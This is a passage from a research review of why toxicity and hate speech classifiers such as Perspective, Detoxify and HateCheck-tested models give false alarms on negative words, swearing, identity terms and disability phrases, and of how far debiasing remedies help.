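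The two measures can give different results. When Nejadgholi and colleagues mixed the very negative adjectives with the very positive ones, the added sentences still raised the toxicity score by 0.11 on average, because half of them were very negative, but the concept score was only 0.01, because the mixture has no consistent direction. A high concept score therefore suggests that the network treats words of one valence level as similar and connects what they share with toxicity.

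Among the other labels, insult had concept scores of 0.92 for very negative adjectives and 0.77 for negative ones, while threat and obscenity had scores of almost zero. The model has apparently learned to associate unflattering adjectives with insults rather than with every kind of abuse.

For merely negative adjectives, the toxicity result depended heavily on which 50 sentences the researchers drew. The standard deviation was 0.26, compared with 0.04 for very negative adjectives. Some of the milder words probably raise the score much more than others, but Nejadgholi and colleagues don't report results for individual words.

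### People, things and named groups

The score of 0.56 is defensible, because "I saw these people. They are terrible." condemns people. But after a random tweet, "they" could refer to anything. The experiment therefore shows that the model uses negative valence, but not how often it is wrong to do so.

Nejadgholi and colleagues came closer to testing harmless text when they replaced "They" with "These things". The concept scores for toxicity then fell to zero at every valence level. With "These people", the scores were 0.93 for very negative adjectives and 0.83 for negative ones. So the model's response to negative adjectives depends on what they describe, which counts against a simple valence shortcut.

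However, a concept score measures only whether a step raises the toxicity score, not by how much. If a step towards "These things are terrible" lowered the score slightly and one towards "These things are wonderful" lowered it a lot, both would have a concept score of zero, even though the negative word still made the text look more toxic than the positive one did. The researchers report average changes in the toxicity score only for sentences with "They", so a smaller effect of this kind remains possible. Balkır and colleagues found that some other classifiers do flag hostile remarks about objects.

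The researchers also used the names of seven social groups as the subject. These are the concept scores for toxicity:

| Subject | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| These things | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| These people | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Trans people | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Immigrants | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
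| Muslims | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Black people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Gay people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Disabled people | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Praise of Muslims, Black people and gay people usually raised the toxicity score, though it should not. A step towards very positive sentences about Black people raised the score for 92% of tweets, by an unknown amount. For these three groups, the group's name affects the score more than the adjective does, even though Unitary trained this model specifically to reduce bias against comments that mention identity groups.

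The model may make the opposite mistake with disabled people and miss insults against them. Negative adjectives hardly ever raised the score, and very negative ones raised it for fewer than half of the tweets. A developer who checked only for false alarms would overlook this problem.

### Do the vectors capture valence?

A concept activation vector can represent something other than the intended concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed this with a network that recognises objects in photographs. The usual way to find a vector is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate the network's representations of images with and without an object. For each of 148 objects, the researchers trained a normal probe and collected images that it misclassified as containing the object. They then trained a second probe with those images in place of the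 ones that did contain it.

The second probe for "horse" was therefore never given a picture of a horse as a positive example. Yet these probes identified their objects with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the normal probes and 50% for guessing. The two vectors for an object also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction. The vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that the normal probes rely heavily on features that merely accompany the object.

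This criticism applies only partly to the toxicity experiment. Nejadgholi and colleagues averaged representations instead of training a probe, which could have relied on any feature that happened to separate two sets of examples. Their sentences also differ only in the adjective, so they contain no equivalent of a photograph's background.

But very negative adjectives share more than low valence. Many are also intense, and many are typical insults. The vector could represent "adjective that people use as an insult", in which case the high concept score would reveal little about "sad" or "lonely". The average rise of 0.22 doesn't depend on the vectors, so this criticism doesn't apply to it, but it too comes from adjectives that differ in more than valence.

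### Words from the news

*From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) tested a much wider range of words. Political scientists had begun using tools such as Perspective to measure the tone of political debate, and Hede and colleagues wanted to know whether the scores were valid for television news.

The researchers collected 51 transcripts from February 2019, 17 each from Hannity on Fox News, The Rachel Maddow Show on MSNBC and PBS NewsHour. One person marked the turns in which a speaker was notably uncivil or civil. Two others then rated 219 passages of about 200 words on four scales, including one from polite to rude. Some passages were notably civil, some were notably uncivil and others were chosen at random.

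| | Hannity | Rachel Maddow | PBS NewsHour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incivility of passages, human rating from 1 to 10 | 7.09 | 4.97 | 3.87 |
| Average Perspective score of passages | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Uncivil turns per programme, human reader | 4.53 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| Turns with a Perspective score of 0.5 or more, per programme | 6.18 | 0.29 | 1.41 |

People considered PBS the most civil of the three, but Perspective ranked it less civil than MSNBC on both measures, with almost five times as many high-scoring turns per programme.

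To find out why, Hede and colleagues selected 2,671 words that contributed most to the differences between the programmes' scores. They put each word into five sentences: "We wrote ___ on the page", "They whispered ___ to themselves", "I erased the word ___ from the page", "You didn't write ___" and "Did he say ___?" None of these sentences harms anyone, even with an offensive word in the gap. Two of the researchers judged 65 of the words offensive and set them aside.

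A word counted as an error trigger if Perspective scored at least one of its five sentences 0.5 or higher. The published list has 50 such words, counting variant spellings separately. Of these, 23 words, including "killed", "murdered", "shooting" and "raped", concern violence, death or sex. Another 17, including "gay", "Muslim" and "homophobic", concern identity. The remaining 10 include "dirty", "garbage" and "brain".

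"Killed" and "raped" report events rather than express evaluations or emotions, and people need them to describe what has happened to themselves or others. The researchers suggest that Perspective associates such words with toxicity because toxic comments online often threaten death or sexual violence. The test sentences contain no threat and no victim, so a high score clearly reflects a shortcut.

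Another 325 words never reached 0.5 but had higher average scores than ordinary words. They include "crying", "painful", "horrors", "abused", "death" and "illness". The increase can be tiny, because the researchers counted any word that scored more than two standard deviations above the average for 742 common words. That average was 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so a score just over 0.11 was enough.

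The comparison words also came from speaker turns that Perspective had scored below 0.15, which made it even easier for a word to get onto the list. The list of 325 also includes "eggs", "oxygen", "welcome" and "ovations". A word's presence on the list is therefore weak evidence that Perspective connects the word's negative meaning with toxicity.

The test sentences are also unnatural. People are unlikely to write "They whispered killed to themselves", and Perspective's training data probably contained few sentences like it. Real reports of a killing could score higher or lower.

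Perspective takes some account of context. Of the 65 offensive words, only 54% produced a score above 0.5 in any of the five sentences, whereas a filter that only looked for offensive words would have flagged all of them.

The trigger words help explain the misranking. An error trigger appeared in 196 PBS segments and 55 MSNBC segments. But Perspective also missed sarcasm, which was common on MSNBC. In one passage, a speaker says sarcastically that the president will soon claim to have invented baseball, rap music and the summer holiday. Human raters gave the passage 7.63 for incivility, while Perspective gave it 0.10. Both problems make PBS look less civil relative to MSNBC than it is, and Hede and colleagues did not measure how much each contributed.

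Jigsaw replaced Perspective's models after this experiment, so the current service may give these words different scores.

### Errors on real comments

Sentences built for a test don't reveal how often negative words cause false alarms in practice. Xiang, MacAvaney and colleagues (2021), in *ToxCCIn*, looked at the mistakes of a classifier on Civil Comments. Their model gives every word, or part of a word, its own toxicity score, taking the surrounding text into account. The comment's score is the highest of these:

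comment score = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

The design makes it easy to find the word that caused a false alarm. Negative words, usually adjectives such as "disgusting", "lazy" and "incompetent", were one major source of these errors. These words are all evaluative, and none of the examples is an emotion word. Xiang and colleagues don't say how many errors each word caused.

The model wrongly flagged about 12% of the harmless comments in the test. The rate would probably be lower on an ordinary forum, because the researchers deliberately included many harmless comments with words common in toxic ones, such as "pathetic" and "ridiculous". A standard classifier they trained for comparison flagged about 33% of the same comments, so letting a single word decide the score did not cause most false alarms.

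Some errors have nothing to do with what a word means. The model gave a score of 0.979 to the ending "nt" in "magnificient", a misspelt compliment to a politician. The researchers suspect this is because "ignorant" and "arrogant" end in the same letters.

For Perspective, the overrated comments that Kumar and colleagues read point to profanity as a much bigger problem than negativity.

### Grief, fear and accounts of suffering

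None of these experiments tested statements such as "I am grieving for my father" or "I'm scared of the operation". Published tests on first-person statements of sadness, fear or grief, posts about mental illness, or victims' accounts seem to be very rare. The claim that classifiers penalise people for describing their own suffering is therefore mostly inferred from other kinds of text.

The inference from adjectives is weak because a model could have learned to distinguish judgments of other people, such as "They are terrible", from statements that judge nobody, such as "I am miserable". Unitary's model apparently learned to distinguish people from things. Most negative words for reactions are not abusive, so a model may also be less likely to learn from training comments to connect them with toxicity.

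Nejadgholi and colleagues chose adjectives that can describe people, which would include both "sad" and "terrible". But they report only averages for each valence level, which could hide a large difference between words like "sad" and words like "terrible". They offer "Muslims are grieving" as an example of a negative sentence that isn't abusive, but don't report a score for it.

The 325 words with slightly raised scores in the news experiment include a few for feelings or their expression, such as "crying", "hate" and "infuriating". "Sad", "afraid" and "grief" are not among them, but it is unclear whether the researchers tested those words.

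In accounts of suffering, words for events are a more serious concern than words for feelings. A survivor who writes "I was raped" has to use a word that led Perspective to score a harmless sentence at 0.5 or higher. Hede and colleagues quote a PBS segment in which a woman describes being sexually abused and calls her abusers "disgusting" and "evil". Her account contains both event words and harsh judgements, as such accounts often will. The researchers don't report the segment's score.

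*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) provides indirect evidence about emotion words in ordinary posts. The study used a regression to predict the scores of 500 tweets from the number of words in various categories, taken from a program whose categories include negative emotion and sadness. Swear words and sexual words significantly raised the scores of Perspective and both versions of Detoxify. No category of negative emotion appears among the significant predictors.

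The regression was probably too weak to detect an effect of negative emotion words. Resende and colleagues also ran it on VADER, a sentiment tool that works from a list of positive and negative words. VADER's negativity score must rise when a tweet contains more of its negative words, yet no category of negative emotion was significant there either. The categories also overlap (the program counts "cried" under ten of them), so their effects are hard to separate in only 500 tweets.

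### Pessimistic and fearful posts with low scores

Two recent studies of social media used Perspective to measure toxicity and another model to measure emotion. Neither found that pessimistic or fearful writers tended to have high toxicity scores, a pattern we would expect if negative emotion strongly raised the scores.

*Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* covers Twitter and Reddit discussions of two presidential elections and the QAnon conspiracy theory. The researchers calculated the correlation between pessimism and toxicity for each combination of platform, topic and party. All twelve correlations were negative, from -0.08 to -0.31. Each discussion involved between about 10,000 and one million users, so sample size is not the problem.

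The correlations are weak, however. The strongest accounts for only about 10% of the variation in toxicity. The researchers also combined each user's posts before scoring them, so the correlations compare users rather than individual posts. A user who mostly insults opponents would score high on toxicity and probably low on pessimism, because the emotion model would be more likely to detect anger. Users like this could produce a negative correlation even if pessimistic words slightly raised a post's toxicity score.

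In the same study, about 60% of the less active Reddit users with toxicity scores between 0.2 and 0.4 wrote text that VADER rated as strongly negative. Perspective can therefore give very negative writing a fairly low score, though this doesn't show whether the same users would have scored even lower with less negative words.

*Israel-Hamas War on X* (Elmas, Silva and colleagues, 2026) measured toxicity and fear in tweets from the first months of the war. Eleven groups of accounts appeared to coordinate their posts, and the study compared these groups with all other users in the dataset. The table shows the median user's scores for some of these groups.

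| Group of accounts | Fear | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Tanzeem | 0.933 | 0.202 |
| HuT | 0.837 | 0.306 |
| AntiIran | 0.832 | 0.174 |
| Hospital | 0.524 | 0.279 |
| Users outside the groups | 0.613 | 0.237 |

The most fearful group, Tanzeem, was less toxic than ordinary users, while the second most fearful, HuT, was the most toxic of all. Across the 11 groups, median fear and median toxicity correlate at about -0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few groups. Elmas and colleagues likewise conclude that emotion and toxicity were uncorrelated in their data.

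Five of the 11 groups, including AntiIran and Hospital, had only 6 to 11 accounts. The accounts in each group mostly retweeted the same people or copied the same text, so they don't provide independent evidence. Tanzeem posted mainly in Arabic and Urdu, and the researchers warn that both models may be less accurate for such groups. The dataset also left out tweets with derogatory keywords, including some of the most toxic tweets.

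It's also unclear whether the fear scores measure the writer's own fear. Even users outside the groups had a median score of 0.613, probably because the emotion model detects fear in almost any tweet about attacks and casualties.

These two studies make it unlikely that fear or pessimism dominates Perspective's scores. They do not rule out a smaller effect like the one Nejadgholi and colleagues found, especially since that experiment used a different classifier. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.85 between Perspective and Detoxify scores on tweets. The scores therefore share about 72% of their variation, which is enough to expect similar results for most texts. But the two classifiers could differ greatly on a small class of texts, such as posts about a death in the family, without much effect on the overall correlation.

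## Do swear words and identity terms trigger a toxic label by themselves?

Researchers have tested swear words and names of social groups much more thoroughly than words for feelings. Perspective often gives a friendly comment a high toxicity score if it contains even one swear word. Hate speech classifiers usually don't flag harmless swearing, but several have flagged harmless sentences that merely name a group.

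### Why people swear

Emphatic swearing strengthens another word, as in "fucking amazing". Cathartic swearing lets out pain or frustration, as in "Shit, I forgot my keys". Friends and fans swear out of affection, for example by calling a singer a "bad bitch". People also swear about themselves, as in "I was drunk as shit".

Pamungkas, Basile and Patti (2020), in *Do You Really Want to Hurt Me?*, measured how often swearing on Twitter is abusive. They took 1,320 tweets with at least one swear word from an existing collection built for research on offensive language, and judged each of the 1,511 swear words separately. A word counted as abusive if the writer used it to insult or abuse a person or group. Two of the researchers judged every word and agreed on 86% of them, and the third settled the rest.

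They found 59% of the swear words harmless, mostly emphatic or cathartic. Even in the tweets that the original collection labels offensive, 56% were harmless, because that collection counts a tweet as offensive for profanity alone. The share varied widely from word to word:

| Swear word | Harmless uses |
|---|---|
| damn | 81% |
| fucking | 71% |
| shit | 66% |
| fuck | 64% |
| bitch | 37% |
| bullshit | 18% |
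| asshole | 10% |

The choice of swear word gives a classifier some information, but not enough to classify text reliably. A simple classifier that received only the swear word was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 59% for always answering "harmless". Adding neighbouring words, sentiment, emotion and grammar never raised its accuracy above 68.6%.

Pamungkas and colleagues also trained BERT, a language model that takes the whole tweet as input. It wrongly marked 25 of 84 harmless swear words as abusive and missed 20 of 65 abusive ones. They had fewer than 1,400 training examples, so more data might help. In *Investigating the role of swear words in abusive language detection tasks*, Pamungkas, Basile and Patti (2022) improved abuse detection on several datasets by giving the models information on whether each swear word was abusive.

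### Perspective's scores for harmless swearing

Surge AI, a data-labelling company, tested Perspective on swearing in real posts. "Holy shit. This album is fucking amazing!" scored 0.93, while "Holy cow. This album is amazing" scored 0.25. The company's labellers, all native English speakers, then gathered 500 harmless and 500 toxic social media posts containing swear words. Perspective gave scores above 0.9 to 61% of the harmless posts and 87% of the toxic ones.

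Among posts with swearing, a toxic post is thus only about 1.4 times as likely as a harmless one to score above 0.9. If half of a site's posts with swearing were toxic, about 59% of those scoring above 0.9 would be toxic, so a high score would be weak evidence of toxicity.

The labellers did not draw the posts at random, and Surge AI doesn't explain how they searched or whether they saw Perspective's scores while choosing. The 61% may therefore not hold for harmless swearing in general. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in the result, because it blames such errors on labellers who lack fluent English and sells labelling by fluent speakers. However, it published the posts, so others can check them.

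According to Surge AI, Jigsaw told raters not to label positive swearing as toxic, because it is unlikely to drive people away. But Hartmann and colleagues describe looser instructions, under which rudeness alone was enough for a toxic label. Jigsaw may have used different versions at different times. If raters did receive the note about positive swearing, the high scores must come from raters who ignored it or from how Jigsaw collected the comments.

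Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, found the same weakness with SASS, a set of 250 short texts that they wrote to expose Perspective's mistakes. Perspective scored all 18 of the set's harmless texts with swear words above 0.5. The language model GPT-3 called 83% of these texts toxic when its prompt included two labelled examples, but only 33% without examples. The examples made GPT-3 stricter in general, since it also began to call 28% of neutral sentences toxic.

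SASS shows that Perspective can rank texts in the wrong order. Perspective gave the category with the harmless swearing an average score of 0.81, and demeaning stereotypes, such as a claim that boys are better at maths, an average of 0.32. The researchers' own ratings were almost the reverse, at 0.05 and 0.81. Because the SASS texts were written to fool a classifier, they can't show how often Perspective fails on ordinary comments.

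Piedras and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which adding a swear word to "You are great" raised Perspective's score from 0.03 to 0.82. The two sentences differ only by the swear word, so it must have caused the rise. Jigsaw has since replaced that version of Perspective.

### Sites that forbid swearing

Some websites don't allow swearing, for example because children read them. Their operators would consider a high score for "fucking amazing" correct, because the comment breaks their rules. Surge AI accepts this, and adds that flagging all profanity can make sense if Perspective is only a first filter and people make the final decision. Piedras and colleagues also acknowledge that some people find swear words toxic in themselves, and see no clear way to settle the question.

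This is a good argument for detecting profanity, but a weak one for including it in a toxicity score. Sites that forbid swearing can already use Perspective's separate profanity score, while sites that allow it have no equally simple way to remove the effect of swear words from the toxicity score.

Using a classifier as a first filter also gives moderators harmless posts to review. Pamungkas and colleagues cite a finding that 7.7% of random tweets contain a swear word, or about 770 in 10,000. If 59% of those were harmless and 61% of the harmless ones scored above 0.9, moderators would have to review about 280 harmless posts for their swearing alone. The 59% and 61% figures come from collections that were not random, so this is only a rough illustration.

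### How HateCheck works

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, built their test sentences to show which kinds of text a hate speech classifier gets wrong:

1. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. This produced a list of 59 abilities that a classifier might need.
2. They kept 29 that they could test with short English texts whose correct label is clear. Of these tests, 18 use hateful texts and 11 use harmless ones.
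3. They wrote most texts as templates with a gap for the name of a group, and filled the gap with seven groups. Each harmless text is a small change to a hateful one, such as "I love immigrants" instead of "I hate immigrants".
4. Five trained annotators judged each of the 3,901 texts. The researchers removed every text on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label, along with all others from the same template. That left 3,728.

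HateCheck tested two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja, and two BERT models trained on the Davidson and Founta tweets. The table shows the percentage of texts that each classifier labelled correctly. Counter-speech means replies that object to hate.

| Test | BERT, Davidson | BERT, Founta | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless profanity | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
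| Neutral statements naming a group | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Positive statements naming a group | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
| All hateful texts | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |

SiftNinja did well on harmless texts only because it flagged almost nothing, and it missed 91% of the hateful ones. The BERT model trained on the Davidson tweets flagged about four in five neutral statements, such as "I live with two Muslims", so a group's name was usually enough to trigger a flag.

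Perspective flagged 16% of the neutral statements but 96% of the negated hate, so the identity term alone can't explain most of its errors on negated hate. The combination of the identity term and hostile words such as "die" apparently triggered the toxic label, despite the negation that made the sentence harmless.

### Why harmless profanity passes this test

The near-perfect results on harmless profanity don't necessarily contradict Surge AI's test, since the two tests used different scores. Röttger and colleagues used Perspective's score for attacks on identity, with a threshold of 0.5, because it is closer to hate speech. Surge AI used the toxicity score.

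The BERT models had learned from different labels too. Röttger and colleagues counted merely offensive tweets as not hateful, so the training data contained a lot of swearing labeled not hateful. If offensive tweets counted as toxic, a model trained on the Davidson tweets would learn nearly the opposite. Whether a swear word becomes a shortcut therefore depends on how the comments are labeled as well as on the comments themselves.

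Röttger and colleagues conclude that three of the classifiers can distinguish harmless from hateful profanity, because they did well on both kinds of sentence. But the hateful sentences name a group, while harmless ones such as "I wish someone could get me the fuck out of here" do not. A classifier could therefore pass both tests by labeling any swearing that appears with a group's name as hateful. Harmless sentences that contain both a swear word and a group's name, such as "These women are fucking brilliant", would be a better test.

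### Newer models on HateCheck

Newer language models have improved on these results, though unevenly. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports average error rates for the openly available models Llama-3, Mistral and Flan-T5. Llama-3 flagged 6% of harmless profanity, 8% of neutral statements about groups and 15% of positive ones, but 37% of negated hate and 94% of counter-speech that quotes hate. Flan-T5 flagged 26% of harmless profanity, so the shortcut for swear words can appear in hate speech detection too.

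The four models that Wang and Song tested in September 2026 had balanced accuracies between 95.3% and 96.6%, compared with 68.9% for Perspective in 2020. Even if the weakest of the four had made all its mistakes on counter-speech, it would have misjudged only about a third of those texts. HateCheck has been public since 2020, so its sentences could be in the models' training data, which may explain part of the improvement.

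Some of the remaining errors are false negatives. Two of the four models missed hateful statements about women more often than identical statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. One of them classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but labelled the same sentence as hate when it named any other group. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not close the gap.

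### Reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur is both an offensive word and an identity term. In HateCheck, the four classifiers correctly labelled only 19% to 40% of harmless reclaimed slurs, and Perspective mislabelled every example with a reclaimed form of the n-word.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight newer systems based on language models, four of them built for moderation, on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. No system reliably agreed with these judgments, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the systems' explanations more than their decisions.

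Not all of these errors come from shortcuts. The community members answered assuming that the writer belonged to the group, which a post often doesn't reveal. A classifier that reads only the post may be unable to reach their answer.

### How "gay" became a sign of toxicity

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced Jigsaw's false alarms about identity terms to the training data. Their neural network, trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. In a similar example from slides on Data Council's website, "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82.

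The researchers compared how often each term occurred in toxic comments and in all comments. The last column of the table is an estimate from those figures, assuming that 9.6% of all comments are toxic, as in the test data.

| Term | In toxic comments | In all comments | Toxic share of comments with the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | about 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | about 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | about 38% |
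| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | about 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | about 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | about 6% |

On these figures, "gay" multiplies the odds of toxicity by about 13, twice the factor for "miserable" in the invented example. The estimates for rare terms are rough because the published percentages are rounded.

To measure the effect on the network, Dixon and colleagues put identity terms into templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___". This gave 77,000 phrases, half of them toxic. They then added up how far each term's false positive rate was from the overall rate, as Seshadri and colleagues later did. The total would be zero if every term had the same false positive rate.

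They then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data. These passages contained the over-represented terms, and there were enough of them to bring the share of toxic examples for each term down to the average. They did this separately for comments of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short. As a control, they trained another network with 4,620 random Wikipedia passages added instead.

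| Training data | Total difference in false positive rates | AUC on ordinary comments |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.1 | 0.960 |
| With random passages | 77.7 | 0.957 |
| With passages containing the terms | 52.9 | 0.959 |

The targeted passages reduced the total by 29%, while the random ones did not reduce it. This is strong evidence that the imbalance in the data caused part of the problem, because the two sets of passages differed mainly in whether they contained the terms. Accuracy on ordinary comments hardly changed, so a test on such comments alone would not have revealed the bias.

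However, most of the difference between terms remained. The added passages were encyclopedia text, which doesn't resemble a comment like "I am a gay man".

### Sentences that differ in the speaker's group

Journalists later found the same pattern in Perspective. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports a test of 198 phrases in English, French and German. "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 32%, and the same sentence with "French man" scored 3%. The comparison changes both race and gender, so it can't show how much each contributed.

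Another sentence, in which the speaker tells his story "as a gay man", scored 30% in English, 71% in German and 5% in French. The language itself may partly explain the German score, since Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages.

At a threshold of 0.8, a site would publish all these comments. But when a comment's starting score is higher, anything else that raises it, such as a swear word or a complaint, is more likely to push it over the threshold. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which a later version of Perspective labelled 49% fewer of the same texts toxic, so the current version may score these sentences differently.

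### Disability and mental illness

Phrases for disability and illness can name a group and also have a negative meaning. Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, give Perspective's scores for short statements that differ only in how they describe people:

| Description | Statement about oneself ("I am ...") | Promise of support ("I will fight for ...") |
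|---|---|---|
| Mental illness | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Deaf | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Blind | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| None ("a person", "people") | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Tall | 0.03 | – |

None of these statements harms anyone. The low score for "tall" shows that describing oneself does not by itself raise the score. A promise to fight for people with mental illnesses scored nearly four times as high as a promise to fight for people in general, so support for the group did not prevent a high score.

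The effect was much smaller in real sentences. Hutchinson and colleagues took 1,000 sentences from Reddit and replaced "he" or "she" with one of 56 phrases for people with disabilities. Phrases that disability guidelines recommend, such as "a person with depression", raised the toxicity score by only 0.007 on average. Phrases that the guidelines advise against, such as "an insane person", raised it by 0.057. The other words in a longer comment probably outweigh the phrase, so short statements about oneself are most at risk of being mislabeled as toxic.

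The training data may explain this. In Civil Comments, 21% of the 4,889 comments that mention mental illness are toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. The comments that mention mental illness also contain words such as "homeless", "guns" and "drugs" unusually often. Hutchinson and colleagues found this after balancing toxic and harmless comments, so it isn't just a result of the higher toxicity.

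A high score for "I am a person with mental illness" could therefore come from the name of a group, the negative meaning of "illness" or the violent topics that often accompany mentions of mental illness. The test can't separate these causes. The sentence is close to an account of suffering, but it states a condition and doesn't express a feeling. Comparing "I am a person with depression" with "I felt sad all week" and "I felt calm all week" would help separate the effect of naming a group from the effect of expressing emotion.

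### Comparing the kinds of word

Swear words have the strongest measured correlation with the toxic label, at 0.67 in the Founta tweets, compared with 0.04 for neutral identity terms. A single identity term can still be a strong sign of toxicity in a particular dataset. In the Wikipedia comments, the odds of a toxic label are 13 times as high when a comment contains "gay", but the word's correlation with the label is only about 0.12 because it is rare. Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for emotion words.

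A word is a spurious shortcut if it raises the toxicity score of a text that people agree is harmless. Profanity is the hardest kind of word to call spurious, because people don't always agree that swearing is harmless. They readily agree that "I am a gay man" and "I am grieving for my father" are harmless. Evaluative words such as "disgusting" fall in between, because their effect depends on the target.

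The kind of word that causes the most errors depends on what the classifier is meant to detect. Profanity is probably the main cause for Perspective's toxicity score, since it explained most of the overrated comments that Kumar and colleagues read. For the BERT models trained to detect hate speech, harmless profanity caused almost no errors, while neutral statements about groups caused many. False alarms about identity terms fall mainly on comments about a few groups, so they can do a lot of damage even if they are a small share of all errors.

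## Can the shortcut be trained away?

On the evidence so far, the shortcut can be only partly trained away. In some experiments, changes to the training data or procedure have cut false alarms triggered by mentions of social groups by half or more. False alarms triggered by swear words have been harder to reduce, and the largest reductions came with many more missed toxic comments. Nobody appears to have measured whether any remedy reduces false alarms triggered by words for feelings.

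Researchers have tried five main kinds of remedy:

- Balancing or filtering changes which comments the model learns from, as Dixon and colleagues did when they added harmless Wikipedia passages.
- Penalties on listed words discourage the model from relying on those words.
- Attention regularisation needs no list. It pushes the model to use more of the sentence around every word.
- Counterfactual training adds edited copies of comments in which a small change reverses the label.
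- Relabelling corrects the labels themselves.

### Debiasing the Founta tweets

Zhou and colleagues tested several remedies on the Founta tweets, in which swear words are strongly associated with the toxic label. Without any of these remedies, their model was 94.2% accurate on 12,893 test tweets. Yet it marked 64.7% of the harmless tweets with swear words as toxic, along with 85.7% of those with slurs or similar terms and 10.2% of those with neutral identity terms.

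Their first remedy trains two models as an ensemble. The bias-only model receives nothing but counts of the listed words, while the full model reads the whole tweet. During training, the two predictions combine as follows:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) · log b)

Here p is the full model's prediction, b is the bias-only model's prediction, and g(x) is the learned weight given to b for tweet x. Suppose a tweet contains "fuck", the bias-only model gives it a 0.9 probability of being toxic, and g(x) is 1. The combined prediction is 0.9 even if the full model's prediction is 0.5, so learning to associate "fuck" with toxicity would do little to reduce the full model's training loss. After training, the researchers discard the bias-only model.

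Zhou and colleagues' second remedy keeps only a third of the training tweets. One method, AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on different parts of the data and drops the tweets that most of them get right, on the theory that such tweets contain shortcuts. Another, DataMaps, tracks a model's confidence in each tweet's correct label during training. Tweets are "easy" if that confidence is high, "hard" if it is low and "ambiguous" if it varies. The researchers trained a separate model on each kind.

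The last three columns show the percentage of harmless tweets with each kind of word that the model marked as toxic.

| Training | Accuracy | Swear words | Slurs and similar terms | Neutral identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 94.2 | 64.7 | 85.7 | 10.2 |
| Ensemble, swear words only | 89.7 | 43.7 | 85.7 | 14.0 |
| Ensemble, all listed words | 90.4 | 44.6 | 71.4 | 11.2 |
| Random third of the data | 94.1 | 67.2 | 83.3 | 9.3 |
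| AFLite | 93.9 | 68.0 | 85.7 | 11.3 |
| Ambiguous tweets | 94.3 | 64.4 | 85.7 | 7.4 |
| Hard tweets | 94.5 | 62.0 | 85.7 | 6.3 |
| Easy tweets | 94.0 | 60.3 | 83.3 | 5.9 |

The ensembles prevented about a third of the false alarms on swearing, but they also missed many more toxic tweets. The published rates imply that the test set contained about 200 harmless tweets with swear words and 3,000 toxic ones. Combined with the F1 scores, these counts suggest that the ensemble for swear words raised about 40 fewer false alarms and missed roughly 550 more toxic tweets than the plain model.

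Some of those misses may be correct, because the test tweets were also labelled by raters who dislike swearing. Zhou and colleagues list "I wish I wasn't so annoying like I even piss myself off" among the labelling errors. The ensembles were also better than the plain model at finding toxic sentences without swear words in a separate test set, although no model did well on it.

The rates for slurs rest on very few tweets. They are consistent with a test set of only 14 harmless tweets containing slurs, of which the plain model flagged 12 and the ensemble for all listed words flagged 10. A second experiment, on the Davidson tweets, has the same problem. The ensemble appeared to raise the false positive rate for swear words from 63.6% to 72.7%, but one more flagged tweet out of 11 would explain the change.

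Filtering the training data had little effect on the shortcut for swear words. It worked better for neutral identity terms, where training on the easy, hard or ambiguous tweets reduced the rate to between 5.9% and 7.4%. Swear words correlate more strongly with the toxic label in the easy tweets (0.77) than in the full data (0.67), yet the model trained on the easy tweets did not flag more harmless swearing. This suggests that weakening the correlation in the training data does not guarantee a weaker shortcut in the model.

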